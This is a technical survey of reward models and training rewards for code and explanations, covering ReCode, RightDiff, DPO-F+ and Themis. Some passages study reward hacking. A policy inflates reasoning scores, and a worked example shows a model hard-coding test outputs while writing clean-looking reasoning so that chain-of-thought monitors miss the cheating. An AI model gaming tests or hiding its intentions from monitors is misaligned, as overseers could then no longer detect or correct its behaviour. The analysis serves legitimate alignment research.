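For the explanation, a language model called RoBERTa turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings should get similar lists. The software compares the new explanation with the reference explanations for the same wrong program. If S is the average similarity, the reward is

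R(explanation) = (50 × S − 35) / 3

A similarity of 0.4 earns a reward of −5, 0.7 earns 0 and 1 earns 5. Jiang and colleagues chose these values because most similarities in their data fell between 0.4 and 1. The reward turns positive above 0.7 only because that is the middle of the range, and nobody had checked whether explanations above it were true.

Jiang and colleagues give the explanation's reward at the end of the explanation and the fix's reward at the end of the code, to avoid penalizing a good explanation for a bad fix that follows it. Their formula only partly achieves this, because each token also gets credit for later rewards, discounted by 1% per token. If the fix is 100 tokens long, about 37% of its reward is still credited to the end of the explanation.

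Most of the improvement came from imitation. When asked to explain and then fix its wrong programs, StarCoder fixed 6.4% before imitation, 16.6% after it and 17.6% after reinforcement learning. Jiang and colleagues also had developers and GPT-4 rate explanations of 50 wrong programs on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Rater | StarCoder, untrained | After imitation | After reinforcement learning | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
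|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 1.73 | 2.60 | 2.76 | 3.21 |
| GPT-4 | 1.90 | 2.92 | 3.18 | 3.60 |

Reinforcement learning raised the developers' ratings by only 0.16 points, and it used both rewards at once, so even that gain may not come from the explanation reward. The final score of 2.76 is also low, since a 3 for correctness on the developers' scale means about half the explanation is wrong.

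### Whether resemblance measures truth

The reference explanations are a weak point because Jiang and colleagues counted an explanation as correct if the fix that followed it passed the tests. Under that rule, Reply D's story about integer division would have become a reference.

A working fix is poor evidence that the explanation before it was true, because models apparently don't need a true explanation to write a fix that works. After reinforcement learning, the three models fixed 17.5%, 20.0% and 22.6% of their wrong programs when asked only for a fix, and 17.6%, 20.8% and 23.5% when they had to explain the fault first.

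Even with good references, similarity also distinguishes poorly between good and bad explanations. One program in the paper should have returned "Not Matched!" but returned "Not matched!", with a lowercase m. After imitation training, StarCoder's explanation was that the program stopped before checking every search term, and it received a rating of 1. After reinforcement learning, its explanation was that the test expected different text, and it received a 4. Both explanations begin with the same false sentence and share much of their vocabulary.

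Suppose the better explanation has a similarity of 0.85 to the references and the worse one 0.82. Their rewards are 2.5 and 2.0, a small difference given that only the better one gets the cause right. A true explanation that makes a point the references missed could easily score below both. Similarity helps catch irrelevant answers because it reflects whether an explanation is about the same subject as the references, but it doesn't establish that the explanation is true.

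### Better explanations from rewarding only the repair

In *Direct Repair Optimization*, Koutcheme, Dainese and Hellas (2025) left explanations out of the reward, but the explanations still improved. They used a variant of GRPO to train two models with about 3 billion parameters on 690 wrong programs from an introductory Python course. The model first reasoned in text that wasn't written for the student, then wrote a repair. A repair that passed every test earned 1, plus up to 1 more for staying close to the student's code. A repair that failed some tests but passed more than the student's program earned 0.5, and one that didn't compile lost 1.

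The researchers then asked the models to explain the mistakes in other students' programs. They counted an explanation as accurate only if two language models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both judged it accurate. The share of accurate explanations rose from 49.6% to 59.8% for Qwen and from 37.4% to 43.5% for Llama. Koutcheme and colleagues argue that a model has to notice a mistake before it can either repair or explain it, so practice at one helps with the other. Their argument seems plausible, though no person checked the explanations.

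The models had to explain a student's mistake and also write a hint that didn't give away the answer. The researchers took a version of Llama trained on GPT-4o-mini's repairs and also trained it with the repair reward. The share of its explanations that were accurate rose from 42.9% to 59.4%, but the share of its hints that kept the answer hidden fell from 56.3% to 51.9%. A version trained instead on GPT-4o-mini's feedback kept the answer hidden in 89.3% of its hints, but only 43.5% of its explanations were accurate.

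Repair training improved Llama's diagnosis, and examples of good feedback improved its teaching. Qwen did better on both after learning from the feedback examples, so a reward for repairs can't always replace examples of good explanations.

### Feedback for beginners and for experienced developers

The same true explanation can suit one reader and lose another. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-F+*, tried to train for this by writing two versions of a rubric with seven qualities. Four of the seven show the difference:

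| Quality | For a beginner | For an experienced developer |
|---|---|---|
| Conciseness | Simple words and short sentences | Very little prose, with the changed lines first |
| Explanation | A plain reason for each change | A short design rationale with the main trade-offs |
| Completeness | The fix, plus common beginner mistakes | Edge cases, compatibility and ways the fix could fail |
| Actionability | Code to paste in and a quick check | Steps for the project's own test tools, and a way to undo the change |

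The rubric's other three criteria are technical quality, ease of understanding and relevance to the context. Fang and colleagues based the rubric on earlier studies of what developers value, but the training pairs did not come from developers choosing between pieces of feedback.

For the beginner's version, they started with programs that 53 novices wrote for three exercises. Automatic changes, such as renaming variables, turned these into 534 programs. Three language models then wrote feedback on each program along with a corrected version, and GPT-4 scored the feedback from 1 to 5 on all seven qualities. Feedback counted as acceptable if the corrected program passed every test and its average score was at least 4. Pairing acceptable with unacceptable feedback gave 6,284 preference pairs.

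People reviewed 100 of the scored items, and Fang and colleagues report 95% agreement between annotators. This may mean that the reviewers agreed with one another, which wouldn't show that they agreed with GPT-4.

The rule excludes Reply C, whose code fails, but it could easily accept Reply D. To exclude D, GPT-4 would have to notice that the explanation is false and mark it down heavily. Even with a 2 for technical quality, the average would still reach 4 if the other qualities got two 5s and four 4s.

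### What DPO-F+ adds to DPO

Ordinary DPO uses only the order of two answers, so a narrow win counts the same as a clear one. Fang and colleagues train a small reward model on the same pairs, freeze it, and add its scores to the DPO loss. Leaving out the penalty for drift, the loss for one pair is

−log σ(d + λ × g)

Here d measures how far training has moved the policy from the starting model toward the accepted answer, g is the reward model's score gap between the two answers, and λ sets the weight of g.

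Fang and colleagues write that clear wins cause larger updates than near-ties, but their equation has the opposite effect. The strength of each update is proportional to σ(−(d + λ × g)), and d is zero when training begins. This factor is then 0.48 for a near-tie with λ × g = 0.1 and 0.12 for a clear win with λ × g = 2, so the clear win moves the policy only a quarter as much. Subtracting λ × g instead of adding it would produce the effect they describe, and their software may do that.

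Their settings for training CodeLlama-7B also include a maximum sequence length of 64 tokens. Unless this is a misprint, training used only a fragment of each example, a worse case of the truncation that Chandna and colleagues found in the QuALITY experiment. DPO-F+ clearly did better than DPO on 200 programs for the same three exercises, but these settings make it hard to say why.

| Measure | Starting model | DPO | DPO-F+ |
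|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected program passes, one attempt | 8.4% | 10.9% | 14.2% |
| At least one of five attempts passes | 23.2% | 26.7% | 41.5% |
| GPT-4's average score (1 to 5) | 3.09 | 3.18 | 3.79 |
| GPT-4's score for technical quality | 3.30 | 3.21 | 4.01 |

DeepSeek-V3, a second judge, compared pairs of replies in random order because judges can favour a reply for its position. Between DPO-F+ and DPO, it chose DPO-F+ 56% of the time and DPO 43%. Fang and colleagues also repeated the training with the experienced developer's rubric and tested the models on 300 issues from real projects. DPO-F+ resolved 20, DPO 15 and the starting model 6.

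GPT-4's scores for technical quality are hard to believe given the test results. It gave an average of 4.01 out of 5 to feedback from a model whose corrected programs failed about six times in seven. On the real projects, it gave the starting model 3.77, although that model resolved only 2% of the issues. A model can describe a bug correctly and still get the fix wrong, but this probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

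GPT-4 had also picked the accepted examples, so training on them should raise the scores it gives whether or not the feedback becomes more accurate. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that language models may not judge feedback as developers would, and that they didn't measure whether anyone understood the code better.

### When giving the fix is the worse answer

A student learning to debug may be better off without the fix. In *ACE-RLHF*, Rahman, Kumar and colleagues (2025) trained reward models for a Socratic tutor, which asks questions that lead students to find the bug themselves. The chosen answers in the preference pairs were good tutoring questions. GPT-4 wrote the rejected ones, which were irrelevant, repeated an earlier question, gave the answer directly or came too early. About 2,500 pairs came from earlier work on 38 beginner exercises, and Rahman and colleagues added 90 from competition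 problems.

Reply A is a bad answer under these labels because it states the fix. A better answer would be "When the list is 2, 4, 6, what number does your function divide by?" A programmer with a broken report due in an hour would prefer Reply A. Both judgments are reasonable because the raters want different things from the same request.

This causes trouble if a developer pools labels from students and programmers. If half the raters are students who prefer the question and half are programmers who prefer the fix, Bradley-Terry gives the two replies equal scores. If 70% are programmers, Reply A, the fix, scores about 0.85 higher, and the policy will learn to give students the fix too. To avoid this, either the request must identify the user as a student or the developer must train a separate reward model for students.

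Rahman and colleagues tested four versions of the tutor with ten computer science students, who judged whether its replies matched a list of reference replies. On the beginner exercises, the best version reached an F1 of 81.6%, compared with 45.9% for GPT-4 in an earlier study. That version generated five candidate replies and used the reward model to pick one. But the researchers set the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary, to zero. The five candidates should then have been nearly identical, so the reward model may have contributed little to the score. This version was also the worst calibrated of the four, with its confidence differing from its actual accuracy by 32.5 points on average.

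The students used the tutor's replies, since they kept talking to it until they had fixed the program. In one conversation, the tutor asked four questions before the student had working code. But the scores measure how well the replies matched the references, not whether the students could find their next bug alone.

### Language models as judges of code summaries

A summary of a function should be easier to judge than a piece of tutoring, because the rater only needs to compare the summary with the code. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, collected 1,163 summaries of 198 Java and Python functions. The functions' developers had written some of the summaries, and five language models had written the rest. Nine people with master's degrees in computing rated the summaries from 1 to 5 for content, conciseness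 and ease of understanding, with three raters per summary.

The researchers then gave the same task to language models. The table reports agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Each cell gives the value for Java and then for Python, and the last two columns compare the model's score with the median human score.

| Quality | People with one another | GPT-4-turbo | GPT-3.5-turbo |
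|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 0.81 / 0.69 | 0.58 / 0.63 | 0.18 / 0.17 |
| Conciseness | 0.58 / 0.57 | 0.40 / 0.36 | −0.23 / −0.37 |
| Ease of understanding | 0.62 / 0.56 | 0.29 / 0.44 | 0.41 / 0.25 |

The three CodeLlama models showed almost no agreement with people, and two of them gave nearly every Java summary a 4 for content. The DeepSeek Coder models failed to give a usable verdict on more than half of the summaries. All of these models are old, so the results are weak evidence of how well a current model would do.

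In the same study, GPT-4-turbo was much worse at judging code than at judging summaries, and it accepted half of the incorrect Java functions. Part of the reason may be that Crupi and colleagues checked the model's verdicts on code against tests, but those on summaries against other readers' opinions. A model can predict readers' opinions of a summary without determining whether it is true. The content rating also measures how much of the code's information the summary covers, so a thorough summary with one false claim might still score well.

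The study also casts doubt on using developers' comments as reference summaries, a common practice in automatic scoring. People gave the developers' Java summaries 2.97 for content and GPT-4-turbo's 4.68. Rewarding a model for resembling the developers' comments would push it toward summaries like those readers found less complete.

The scale for ease of understanding gives higher scores to summaries that outsiders can follow. A summary gets a 5 if it needs no special knowledge of the subject, and a 3 if it is easy for developers who know the system. A comment written for three colleagues who have maintained the code for years could deserve a 3 even if it is exactly what they need.

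### What a rater can check by reading

A single rating of an explanation combines at least four judgments: whether it describes the code accurately, answers the question, suits the reader's level, and is the right length. Raters can make some of these judgments much more easily than others.

Length is the easiest feature of an explanation to see, but the right length depends on the reader. The human raters in Crupi and colleagues' study agreed less about conciseness than about content, perhaps partly because they found nearly everything concise. Their average conciseness scores were between 4.45 and 4.92 for every source of Java summaries.

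A rater can usually judge whether an explanation is relevant by reading it, as long as the request is clear. Reply C's explanation doesn't fit the programmer's complaint, so a careful rater could reject it without running any code. If the request is only a pasted error message, the rater has to guess what the programmer wanted to know.

It is harder to judge whether an explanation is at the right level, because an expert can't easily tell what will confuse a beginner, and a beginner may wrongly feel sure they have understood. It is safer to give the explanation to someone at that level and see what they can do with it. A high "understandability" score from GPT-4 is no substitute for this test. Fang and colleagues cite a study by Zi and colleagues in which students on a first programming course took this kind of test and succeeded only 32.5% of the time at understanding code and explanations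 written by language models.

A rater can read the code to check some claims about it, such as which number a function divides by. Checking claims about speed, memory or behaviour on unusual inputs generally requires running the code. One could also test many claims about behaviour by showing a reader only the explanation and asking what the program will return.

From Reply A's explanation, a reader learns that the broken `mean` function divides by one less than the number of items. For 2, 4, 6, the reader works out 12 / 2 and correctly predicts 6. Reply D's explanation is that the function loses the fraction, so its reader works out 12 / 3, finds no fraction to lose, and predicts 4. Running the function shows that 4 is wrong, so the rater doesn't need to be an expert to mark the answer. A second group that sees neither the code nor an explanation would show how many answers people can guess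 correctly.

None of these projects used such a test as a reward. A developer could do so with little effort by having a language model make the predictions, provided it can't see the code. The test wouldn't work for an explanation of why a team chose one design over another, because that kind of explanation doesn't help anyone predict output. It would also be easy to exploit, because a policy could score well by restating the code line by line in English. A reader could predict almost any output from that, but a programmer who already has the code would learn very little.

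## Rewarding the reasoning behind an answer

Before answering a programmer, a model may write pages of reasoning, called its chain of thought. The user often sees only a summary of this reasoning or none of it. Unit tests don't check it, so a reward based only on test results is the same whether the model reasoned carefully or guessed correctly.

A process reward scores the steps that lead to an answer. In programming, those steps have mostly been code. StepCoder, for example, gives a larger penalty to a program that doesn't compile than to one that runs but fails its tests, and PRLCoder scores programs line by line. *ReCode* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model to score the reasoning that comes before the code.

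### Better and worse versions of the same reasoning

Fan and colleagues needed preference pairs made of reasoning, which are scarce. They had a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reason through a programming problem without writing the program, then rewrite its reasoning twice. To improve the reasoning, the model could correct a factual error, cut a redundant step or fill a gap in the logic. To degrade it, the model added flaws such as a misread constraint or a missing step. The researchers told it to make these flaws as subtle as plausible human mistakes.

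The three versions make three pairs, with the improved version ranked above the original and the original above the degraded one. A 7B reward model trained on these pairs with the standard Bradley-Terry loss did best when it used all three kinds. When it used only one kind, training on improved and degraded versions worked best, probably because the difference between them was easiest to learn.

This method takes little labeling work because the label comes from how the text was made, as with the planted bugs that OpenAI used for CriticGPT. But the label is right only if the Qwen model improved or damaged the reasoning as instructed.

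Fan and colleagues tested the reward model on 219 pairs of naturally written reasoning, in which nobody had planted the flaws. GPT-4o and two of the researchers had checked that each pair had one sound and one flawed piece of reasoning, and that the code followed the reasoning in both cases. Guessing would pick the sound reasoning 50% of the time. The reward model picked it 62.6% of the time, up from 53.8% before training, compared with 63.7% for GPT-4-Turbo and 66.9% for DeepSeek-V3.

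### Making the reasoning score depend on the tests

A scorer this unreliable is easy to exploit, so ReCode counts the reasoning score only when the program works. The reward is

format + tests + (tests × reasoning score)

where format is 1 if the reply has the required layout, tests is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise, and the reasoning score runs from 0 to 1. A failing program can earn at most 1, however good its reasoning sounds. A passing program in the right layout earns at least 2.

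Suppose the policy writes three programs for one problem, with reasoning scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and all three fail. If the developer added the reasoning score to the reward, GRPO would give them advantages of −1.22, 0 and +1.22. Training would then push the policy toward the failed program with the highest reasoning score about as strongly as it pushes toward a correct program on other problems. Under ReCode's rule, all three failures earn the same reward, so they have no effect on training.

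If all three pass, the reasoning scores do count, and the advantages are again −1.22, 0 and +1.22. The policy would have learned nothing from this group if tests were the only reward. But GRPO's scaling enlarges small differences in reasoning scores, as it does with F1, so on easy problems the policy may learn from noise in the reward model.

Fan and colleagues also trained a policy with the simple sum. Its reasoning scores climbed to nearly 1.0 within 50 steps while its programming stopped improving, a clear case of reward hacking. Weighting the reasoning score by the share of tests passed worked better than the simple sum but worse than the strict rule.

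### What ReCode gained

The policy was a 7B Qwen code model. The table compares ReCode with GRPO rewarded on tests alone. The average also includes the original versions of HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python tasks.

| Benchmark (% solved) | Starting model | GRPO, tests only | ReCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 84.1 | 81.1 | 86.0 |
| MBPP+ | 71.7 | 75.1 | 76.2 |
| LiveCodeBench, easy | 56.1 | 58.5 | 68.3 |
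| LiveCodeBench, medium | 3.8 | 15.1 | 20.8 |
| LiveCodeBench, hard | 6.9 | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| BigCodeBench, full | 41.0 | 52.0 | 54.0 |
| BigCodeBench, hard | 18.2 | 29.7 | 33.8 |
| Average of nine scores | 50.4 | 54.9 | 58.5 |

The reasoning reward therefore added 3.6 points to the 4.5 that came from tests. The LiveCodeBench percentages imply a set of 166 contest problems, of which ReCode solved 46 and GRPO 39. This seven-problem gap accounts for nearly half of the difference in the average. Still, ReCode did at least as well as GRPO on all nine scores.

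The same reward model also helped a newer 4B policy, which solved 36.1% of the LiveCodeBench problems with it and 32.5% without it. After 400 steps, the 7B policy solved 24.1% with a StepCoder-style reward, 25.3% with ReCode and 27.1% with both. These differences also amount to a few problems.

On LiveCodeBench, ReCode's policy wrote 23.4% fewer tokens than the policy trained on tests alone, so longer reasoning doesn't explain its results. In one example, its reasoning covered negative inputs from the start, while the other policy's reasoning omitted them and its solution failed the stricter tests.

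The weakest part of the case for ReCode is the link between good reasoning and correct code. Fan and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge the reasoning behind about 33,000 programs. The programs passed their tests 27.2% of the time when the judge found no flaw in the reasoning, and 23.3% of the time when it found one. With so many programs, this difference is very unlikely to be chance, but it is only about four percentage points, and most of the passing programs had reasoning that the judge considered flawed. The judge agreed with people on 91 of 100 cases, and its mistakes probably make the link look somewhat weaker than it is, though not by enough to hide a strong one.

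The longest replies in training were 4,096 tokens, but PreciseCoder's 9B model often produced reasoning traces four times as long. Nobody has shown that a reward model can find a single bad step in a trace of that length.

### Right verdicts on the wrong grounds

A judge can also be right by luck. Suppose one judge prefers Reply A, the one-line repair of the `mean` function, to Reply C because A fixes the division, and another prefers A because it is shorter. Both verdicts match the label, but the second judge will choose wrongly when the worse answer is shorter.

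In *RIGHTDIFF*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a generative reward model to find the differences that should decide a comparison. The model lists differences between the two answers, quotes both, and marks each difference as material or immaterial. A difference is material if it changes how useful the answer is, for instance because one answer reaches a different conclusion or fails a requirement. Length and formatting don't count unless the user asked for them. The model then turns the material differences into a short rubric, applies each rule to both answers and picks a winner.

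For training, Chen and colleagues drew on about 109,000 comparisons, including some from Nvidia's HelpSteer3 and some between working programs and copies with planted bugs. A much larger Qwen model wrote a full judgement of each pair without being given the label. When it wrote the rubric, it had its list of differences between the two answers but not the answers themselves. With access to the answers, it could have picked a winner first and written a rubric to justify that choice. Chen and colleagues discarded any judgement that picked the wrong winner or misquoted an answer.

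Chen and colleagues first trained the smaller judge, with 4 or 8 billion parameters, to imitate 50,000 of these judgements. It then judged each remaining pair eight times. For reinforcement learning, they used 5,000 of the pairs it got right between two and six times. These pairs are useful because GRPO can compare the judge's correct and incorrect attempts at them.

During this stage, the reward is

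correct verdict × (evidence matched / evidence in the reference)

The reference is a list of the material differences and rules from the larger model's judgement. Another language model scores each item from 0 to 1 by how well the judge's claims match it. If the list has four items and the judge fully matches two and half-matches a third, the reward for a correct verdict is 2.5 / 4 = 0.625. The reward for a wrong verdict is 0, however many items the judge matches.

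Two further rules make this harder to exploit. Each claim can match only one item, so a vague claim can't match the whole list, and the number of claims that count is capped at the number of items. Without this cap, the judge listed an average of 8.1 differences per pair instead of 3.3.

### How often the grounds were wrong

HelpSteer3's annotators wrote down reasons for their preferences, and Chen and colleagues used these to check the judge's reasons on comparisons where the annotators agreed. But a Qwen model produced the reference evidence for this test, so the comparison with human reasons is indirect. The training references were even less directly based on human reasons, because the human label confirmed only which response was preferred.

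The table shows results for the 8B judge. Evidence recall is the share of decisive reasons the judge found, and the last column gives the rate of correct verdicts without matching evidence.

| Training | Correct verdicts | Evidence recall | Right on wrong grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 68.2% | 42.1% | 27.6% |
| Imitation | 74.5% | 68.3% | 10.8% |
| Imitation, then reward for the verdict alone | 75.1% | 54.1% | 22.5% |
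| Imitation, then verdict reward plus evidence reward | 75.8% | 71.4% | 9.8% |
| Imitation, then RightDiff's full reward | 77.7% | 79.6% | 4.6% |

Rewarding only the verdict made the judge slightly more accurate but doubled the rate of correct verdicts reached for the wrong reasons. A developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed this. It did show up on RM-Bench, where wrong answers can look more polished than right ones. Verdict-only training lowered the judge's RM-Bench score from 73.5% to 71.8%, while the full reward raised it to 76.1%.

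That second result matters because matching evidence doesn't prove that the judge based its verdict on that evidence. The judge could have learned to list the expected differences and still choose by length, but then it should have picked the wrong answer on RM-Bench more often than it did.

RightDiff's results on code are disappointing. It had the best overall RM-Bench score of the models compared, but on the code pairs its 8B judge scored 63.2% and its 4B judge 60.3%. Three other 8B judges did better: RubricARROW (66.6%), JudgeLRM (65.5%) and RubricARM (63.4%). Chen and colleagues don't report the rate of wrong grounds for code separately, so the fall to 4.6% may not apply to code.

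One possible reason is that the larger model that wrote the training judgements was instructed to check the answers against each rule without working out the correct answer itself. That may be sensible when one essay leaves out a required topic, but a judge has to work out what the function should return to see that `len(xs) - 1` gives the wrong average.

Chen and colleagues also used RightDiff's verdicts to train an assistant with DPO. The assistant did better on general chat benchmarks than assistants trained with other reward models. They didn't train an assistant with the verdict-only judge, so it is unclear how much RightDiff's better reasons for its verdicts, rather than its extra accuracy, helped the assistant.

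### The case against scoring private reasoning

Developers also read the chain of thought to catch misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that is easier to monitor because it writes down its intention to cheat. A reward for good reasoning could teach the policy to leave that intention out.

Suppose the tests for a task are weak, and the policy passes them by hard-coding the expected outputs. If it writes this plan down, ReCode's reward model might score the reasoning at 0.1, for a total reward of 2.1. If it writes a textbook derivation first and then hard-codes the outputs anyway, the reasoning might score 0.9, for a total of 2.9. The rule about failing programs doesn't prevent this, because the program passes the tests.

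With the same numbers, a real solution with sound reasoning would also earn 2.9, while a reward based on tests alone would score it no higher than the hard-coded program. Scoring the reasoning may therefore discourage the policy from cheating on problems it can solve, but encourage it to hide its cheating when it can't find a real solution.

OpenAI considers the risk serious enough to avoid such rewards. In September 2026 it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines for reinforcement learning on its most advanced models. One guideline is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guideline applies to future training, and OpenAI hasn't always managed to follow its own policy on this.

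OpenAI admitted in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that graders had seen the chain of thought in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear loss of monitorability, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the safety organization Redwood Research mostly agreed with the analysis.

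This is mild evidence against the strongest version of the worry, because some reasoning can evidently be graded without ruining the record. But the grading was accidental, and OpenAI still expects monitorability to decline under enough pressure. ReCode applies that pressure deliberately, and up to a third of the reward for a correct program depends on how the reasoning looks.

Chains of thought may become harder to monitor even if developers don't score them. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI report that reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can give models more control over what their chains of thought contain. They expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor this way. While developers still depend on the chain of thought to catch cheating, it seems wiser not to score it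 and risk adding to this growing problem, though one could also conclude that they have less to lose by scoring it.

The reasoning was also an imperfect record to begin with. Fan and colleagues started their study of reasoning and correctness with 44,000 programs and dropped about a quarter because the code didn't follow the reasoning before it. They don't report running the same check on the policy before and after ReCode training, which would show whether the reward further weakened the connection between reasoning and code. Even that check would miss reasoning that describes the code accurately but leaves out why the policy wrote it.

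How much this matters depends on what the model does. A small model that writes contest solutions can do little harm, and few people will rely on its reasoning to catch it cheating, so an extra 3.6 points may be worth the risk. If the model is an agent with access to a company's systems, the developer would be giving up a safeguard to gain those points.

### Scoring an argument written for the user

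RightDiff largely avoids this conflict. Chen and colleagues switched off the judge's private thinking mode, so their reward applied to a judgement written for someone to read. An explanation in an assistant's reply is also written for a reader. It should be correct and useful, and a rater can check its claims without assuming that it records how the model reached its answer.

A developer could therefore leave the chain of thought unscored and reward the argument in the reply. Suppose a programmer asks whether to keep users' login sessions in a server's memory or in a database. A good reply would point out that sessions in memory disappear when the server restarts, and that a second server can't read them. A rater can check both claims and see whether they support the reply's recommendation.

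ReCode's rule can't be used for such a question because there is no program to test. A preference label could replace the tests in RightDiff's rule, but if the label favoured the wrong design, a judge that argued correctly for the right one would get no reward.

Rewarding only the reply can also change the private reasoning, since the same model writes both. PreciseCoder's reward scored only code, but its models' reasoning became longer and more tentative.

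## One reward model for several qualities of code: Themis

A preference label records which of two programs a judge chose, but not whether the judge chose it for correctness, speed or clarity. A reward model trained on such labels blends these qualities in proportions that nobody decided on. Paul and colleagues tried to separate them with Themis, a family of reward models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. A developer names correctness, speed, memory use, readability or security in the prompt, and the model scores the code for that quality.

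This could help when unit tests can't show which of two replies is better. Reply A and Reply B both repair the `mean` function, so they pass the same tests, but a reward model prompted to score readability might rate A's single division above B's eight-line loop.

### From a merged commit to a preference pair

To learn the qualities separately, a reward model needs pairs of programs that differ mainly in one of them. Paul and colleagues found many of these pairs in the history of public projects on GitHub. They started with about 28 million commits that each changed a single file, and turned some of them into pairs as follows:

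1. They searched for phrases that suggest a purpose, such as "speed up", "memory leak" or "sql injection", and used the matches to train a small classifier for each quality. The classifiers then found more commits with the same purpose.
2. They kept only commits that maintainers had merged and nobody had later reverted, from projects with at least 15 stars, five contributors and ten reported issues.
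3. Several language models compared the old and new files, because a commit message can be wrong and one commit may do several things. The researchers dropped changes that mixed purposes or had no clear one.
4. A language model wrote a request that either version of the file could plausibly answer, in the style of a search query, a course assignment or a question on Stack Overflow.

The new file becomes the chosen answer and the old file the rejected one. The request must not refer to either version, so a commit that fixed a bug becomes a request to write the program from scratch. These pairs therefore can't teach the reward model how much of a user's code a repair should change.

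Just over a third of the 354,000 training pairs come from commits. The rest include 55,000 programs in which a language model planted bugs, 38,000 machine-written security fixes, and pairs of contest solutions in which one was at least five times as efficient as the other. Another 77,000 pairs come from code search, with a close but wrong answer as the rejected one.

### The prompt and the loss

The prompt tells the model to favour helpful and harmless answers, then describes the quality to judge. For memory use, it gives examples such as avoiding leaks and requires more efficient code to score higher. About 65% of the training examples had a prompt that named one quality, 20% had one that listed all five, and 15% had no such prompt.

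Scores for different qualities don't share a scale, because training only compares answers under the same prompt. If a developer added the five scores, the quality with the widest spread would dominate the total. Standardizing each score within its group, as PreciseCoder does with tests and F1, would prevent this, but the developer would still have to decide how much readability to give up for speed.

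Training minimizes a loss with three terms:

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) − λ log p(chosen) + μ (r_chosen + r_rejected)²

The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. In the second, p(chosen) is the probability that the model would write the chosen answer. Keeping this probability high makes the model less likely to lose its general knowledge of code while it learns to score. The second term's weight, λ, is 0.25 when the models train on code pairs.

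The third term keeps the scores centred on zero. The Bradley-Terry term doesn't change if both scores rise by 100. With μ at 0.001, scores of 1.2 and 0.4 add a penalty of only 0.003, but 101.2 and 100.4 add 40.6. Scores of 50 and −50 add no penalty, because it applies to their sum. When Paul and colleagues raised μ to 0.1 or 0.5, the scores varied too little and accuracy fell.

In the paper's version of the formula, a minus sign in front of the whole expression makes the third term reward large scores. This is probably a misprint, because the paper describes the opposite effect.

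### Accuracy beyond correctness

The Themis benchmark has 8,866 pairs of programs in eight programming languages. A reward model gets a pair right if it scores the better program higher, so guessing would get about 50% right. Athene-RM-70B, a general reward model, was the best existing model in the comparison. AceCodeRM-32B is a code-specific reward model trained on labels from automatically written tests.

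| Reward model | All pairs (%) | Correctness | Speed | Memory | Readability | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Themis-RM-32B | 91.8 | 94.3 | 85.0 | 95.2 | 87.6 | 94.6 |
| Themis-RM-8B | 89.8 | 91.8 | 83.7 | 92.0 | 86.1 | 93.3 |
| Themis-RM-0.6B | 79.3 | 77.0 | 80.0 | 86.9 | 78.8 | 87.7 |
| Athene-RM-70B | 81.2 | 87.7 | 67.1 | 77.2 | 75.5 | 78.3 |
| AceCodeRM-32B | 63.0 | 73.7 | 57.9 | 40.5 | 46.4 | 49.6 |

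Correctness accounts for 54% of the pairs, so it has the largest influence on the overall figure.

Paul and colleagues call existing reward models "largely unusable" for qualities such as speed and security, and write that these models often score at random. That description fits AceCodeRM-32B, which did no better than chance on three of the five qualities. But Athene was right on 67% to 78% of the pairs that tested something other than correctness, which is better than chance, though clearly worse than Themis, especially on speed. ReCode's scorer for reasoning was less accurate on its own test pairs than Athene was on these, and it still helped to train a better policy.

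Some generative reward models did far worse than guessing, and one with 72 billion parameters was right on only 27.9% of the pairs. Paul and colleagues partly blame the coarse scores these models write out. A model that gives both programs a 4 has failed to put the better one first. The models scored each program separately, so the result doesn't show how well they would do if they were given both together.

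### Test pairs from the same pipeline

About 39% of the benchmark's pairs come from the same commit pipeline as the training data, as do 91% of its readability pairs. Paul and colleagues sensibly guarded against overlap by taking the training commits from before March 2019 and the test commits from June 2019 to January 2021, and by using different repositories for each.

These precautions make memorization unlikely, but the two sets still have a lot in common. Similar classifiers and language models selected both, so Themis may have learned those models' criteria for readability. In every commit pair, the better program is also the later version, so a reward model could get many pairs right by detecting signs of revision, such as extra checks or newer library functions. Commits that introduced a bug would test this well, because their earlier version is better.

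The benchmark also includes pairs that other researchers collected. The table compares Themis-RM-32B with Athene on both kinds.

| Quality | Source of the test pairs | Pairs | Themis-RM-32B (%) | Athene-RM-70B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | Themis pipeline | 1,371 | 90.2 | 77.5 |
| Readability | NoFunEval | 128 | 59.4 | 53.9 |
| Memory | Themis pipeline | 252 | 96.0 | 78.2 |
| Memory | NoFunEval | 37 | 89.2 | 70.3 |
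| Security | Themis pipeline | 769 | 94.0 | 77.4 |
| Security | CodePrefBench | 173 | 96.0 | 80.9 |
| Speed | Themis pipeline | 238 | 98.3 | 73.5 |
| Speed | EvalPerf | 212 | 86.3 | 74.5 |
| Correctness | Themis pipeline | 825 | 93.2 | 79.9 |
| Correctness | DebugEval | 724 | 98.3 | 96.0 |

Themis keeps its lead on memory and security. Its lead on speed shrinks from 25 points to 12, and its lead on correctness almost disappears, partly because both models get nearly all the DebugEval pairs right.

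The readability result is the most worrying. Themis-RM-32B was right on 76 of the 128 outside pairs, where guessing would get about 64, and the smallest Themis model did better than the largest. Athene also did badly, so these pairs may be hard. They come from changes that fixed a code analyser's maintainability warnings, which may not match what a reviewer finds readable. Still, nearly all the evidence that Themis can judge readability comes from its own pipeline.

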